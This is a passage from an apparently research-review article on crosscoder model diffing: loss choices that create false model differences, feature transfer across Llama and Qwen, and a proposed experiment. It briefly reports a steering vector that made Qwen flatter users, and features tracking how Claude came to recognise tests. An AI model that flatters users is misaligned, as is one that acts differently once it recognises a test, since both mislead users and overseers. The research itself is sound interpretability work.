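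The other problem can affect concepts that are equally strong in both models. If a concept has an activation of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, one shared feature adds a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, before multiplying by λ. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature add 2 × 1 each, which is also 4, and together they reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss therefore does not favor the shared feature over the pair, which makes the models look different.

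To find the false ones, Minder and colleagues measured how well each chat-only feature could explain the base model's activations. They multiplied the feature's contribution by whatever number β gave the best fit, did the same for the chat model, and took the ratio:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. They counted a feature as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

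To fix this, they replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text. The shared feature in the example now uses one of these places and the pair of features uses two, so training favours the shared one. BatchTopK also doesn't penalise the length of a direction, so training is no longer pushed to shrink it to zero. The table gives the number of features that appeared exclusive to the further-trained model in each pair of models.

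| Models compared | Exclusive with L1 | False | Exclusive with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

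The features that remained for Gemma were interpretable. Some were active when the user stated something false or asked about the model's own feelings, and others corresponded to different reasons for refusing a request. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference between the base and chat models as all of its features did.

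The L1 version exaggerates differences, but the BatchTopK repair may hide some real ones because it favors shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is favored over an exclusive feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that exclusive features also tend to be hard to interpret because they are active too often and on too many unrelated things.

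The models in each of these pairs share an architecture and most of their training, so they should be the easiest to compare. If the choice of training loss can create thousands of false differences between them, an unexplained difference between Claude and Llama deserves at least as much suspicion.

### Features shared across model families

There is some direct evidence that unrelated models share features. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained a crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The two models split text into tokens differently, so the researchers first had to align the activations. They also reserved 5% of the features for one model or the other and made the rest shared.

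They tested the shared part with a steering vector for flattery, found in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the shared features whose Llama directions were closest to the vector and combined the matching Qwen directions, giving closer matches more weight. The resulting vector made Qwen flatter users in much the same way. The crosscoder feature most similar to the original vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.38, so the transfer involved more than copying one matched feature.

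The crosscoder also revealed differences. A feature exclusive to Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Comparing gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek model, the researchers found a feature in gpt-oss for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. All four models are open, and these differences plausibly come from what each developer put into training.

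The researchers chose the 5% figure, so it doesn't measure how different the models are. On artificial data, reserving features this way recovered more of the true differences but usually also produced more false ones.

These models are far from current frontier systems. The largest has about 20 billion parameters, and the crosscoders covered only middle layers. Much of the overlap may come from training on similar web text, and nobody outside the companies knows how much their private data and architectures differ from those of the models studied. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that further training on similar data can abruptly change a model's internal state in ways researchers can't anticipate.

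The effect of long reinforcement learning is also unknown. The Qwen 1.5B result in the table is mildly encouraging, since the repaired crosscoder found no features that clearly belonged only to the model with more reinforcement learning. But that model is very small, and a crosscoder can't show whether a model has started to use an old feature in a new way. Nanda's replication of the workspace experiments on Qwen3.6 27B suggests that some of the broader organisation carries over to a more recent model.

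### What outsiders can infer about a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that black-box access is enough to prove that a model can do something, which takes just one example, but not to study its internal mechanisms.

Even comparing behaviour is difficult. A provider can change a model without changing its name. The accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at identifying prime numbers changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. The product may also include a hidden system prompt, filters or web search, so outsiders can't be sure that the model itself produced a behaviour. For example, an outsider who looked for Claude Opus 4.6's preference for even numbers through the public interface might have wrongly concluded that Anthropic's finding was false.

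Researchers who have the weights can avoid both problems by running a fixed version themselves. To find out whether a difference comes from training data, they also need the data, which many developers who publish weights don't release. Pythia is more useful for this question because its training text is public.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would start with the base and chat versions of every size in one open family, such as Gemma 3. The researchers would choose a few hundred prompts in advance and report every result. They would also record which prompts each model answers correctly, so that a failure at the task isn't mistaken for a missing mechanism.

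For each model, researchers would train several dictionaries with different seeds. Some would have the same number of features for every model, and others would be large enough to reach the same reconstruction error. The researchers would then measure the effect of an intervention, such as swapping the features for Texas and California and counting how often the answer changes to Sacramento. To check the dictionaries, they would analyze the same prompts with a method that doesn't need one, such as tracing neurons.

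A company would then repeat all of this on its own model. Suppose the swap worked on 20% of prompts at 1 billion parameters, 35% at 4 billion and 50% at 27 billion, and on 65% in Claude. Size alone could explain the difference, although only Anthropic could check whether Claude's size fits the trend. If the swap worked on only 30% of prompts in the 27-billion-parameter base model, post-training would be a likely cause of part of the difference. If two seeds on one model gave results 15 points apart, the gap between 50% and 65% would be weak evidence of a real difference.

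The company should also run its internal version of the method on the open models. For example, Anthropic could train the same kind of transcoder for Gemma that it uses for Claude. If this reveals a mechanism in Gemma that outsiders had failed to find, the difference must have come from the tools.

To isolate the effect of post-training, the company could use an approach that Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They start with a dictionary trained on a model before fine-tuning and then fine-tune the dictionary too. Because the new dictionary starts from the old one, researchers can follow individual features instead of matching features between two separately trained dictionaries. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic has already compared stages of training in this general way to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests.

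Several studies have done parts of this experiment. The planning study on Qwen3 covered several sizes of one model family but not Claude, and OpenAI's experiments on models of different sizes compared only reconstruction errors.

The Jacobian lens experiments come closest to answering this. Anthropic tested swaps on the same two-step questions in three Claude models, and Wang and Reid have since used Anthropic's fitting code on Qwen3.6 27B. Nobody has yet reported results on the same questions, scored the same way, for several sizes of Qwen. That test would take far less compute than training new dictionaries.
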